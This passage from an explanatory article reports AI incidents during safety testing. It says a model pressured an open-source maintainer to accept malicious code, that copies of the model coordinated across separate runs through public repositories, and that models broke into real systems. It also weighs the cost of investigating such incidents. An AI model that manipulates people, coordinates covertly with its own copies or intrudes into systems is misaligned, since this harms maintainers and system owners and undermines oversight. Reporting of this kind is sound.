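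Similar behaviour has appeared outside OpenAI. Anderson reports that during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, and copies of the model used public code repositories to coordinate across separate runs. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models broke into real systems during testing.

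One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. A single incident can't settle that judgement about the future. At the same cost per transcript, reconstructing an incident ten times as large would take about $4 million of computing, which a large AI company could easily afford. Somebody would also have to check more than ten thousand pages of AI-written analysis.
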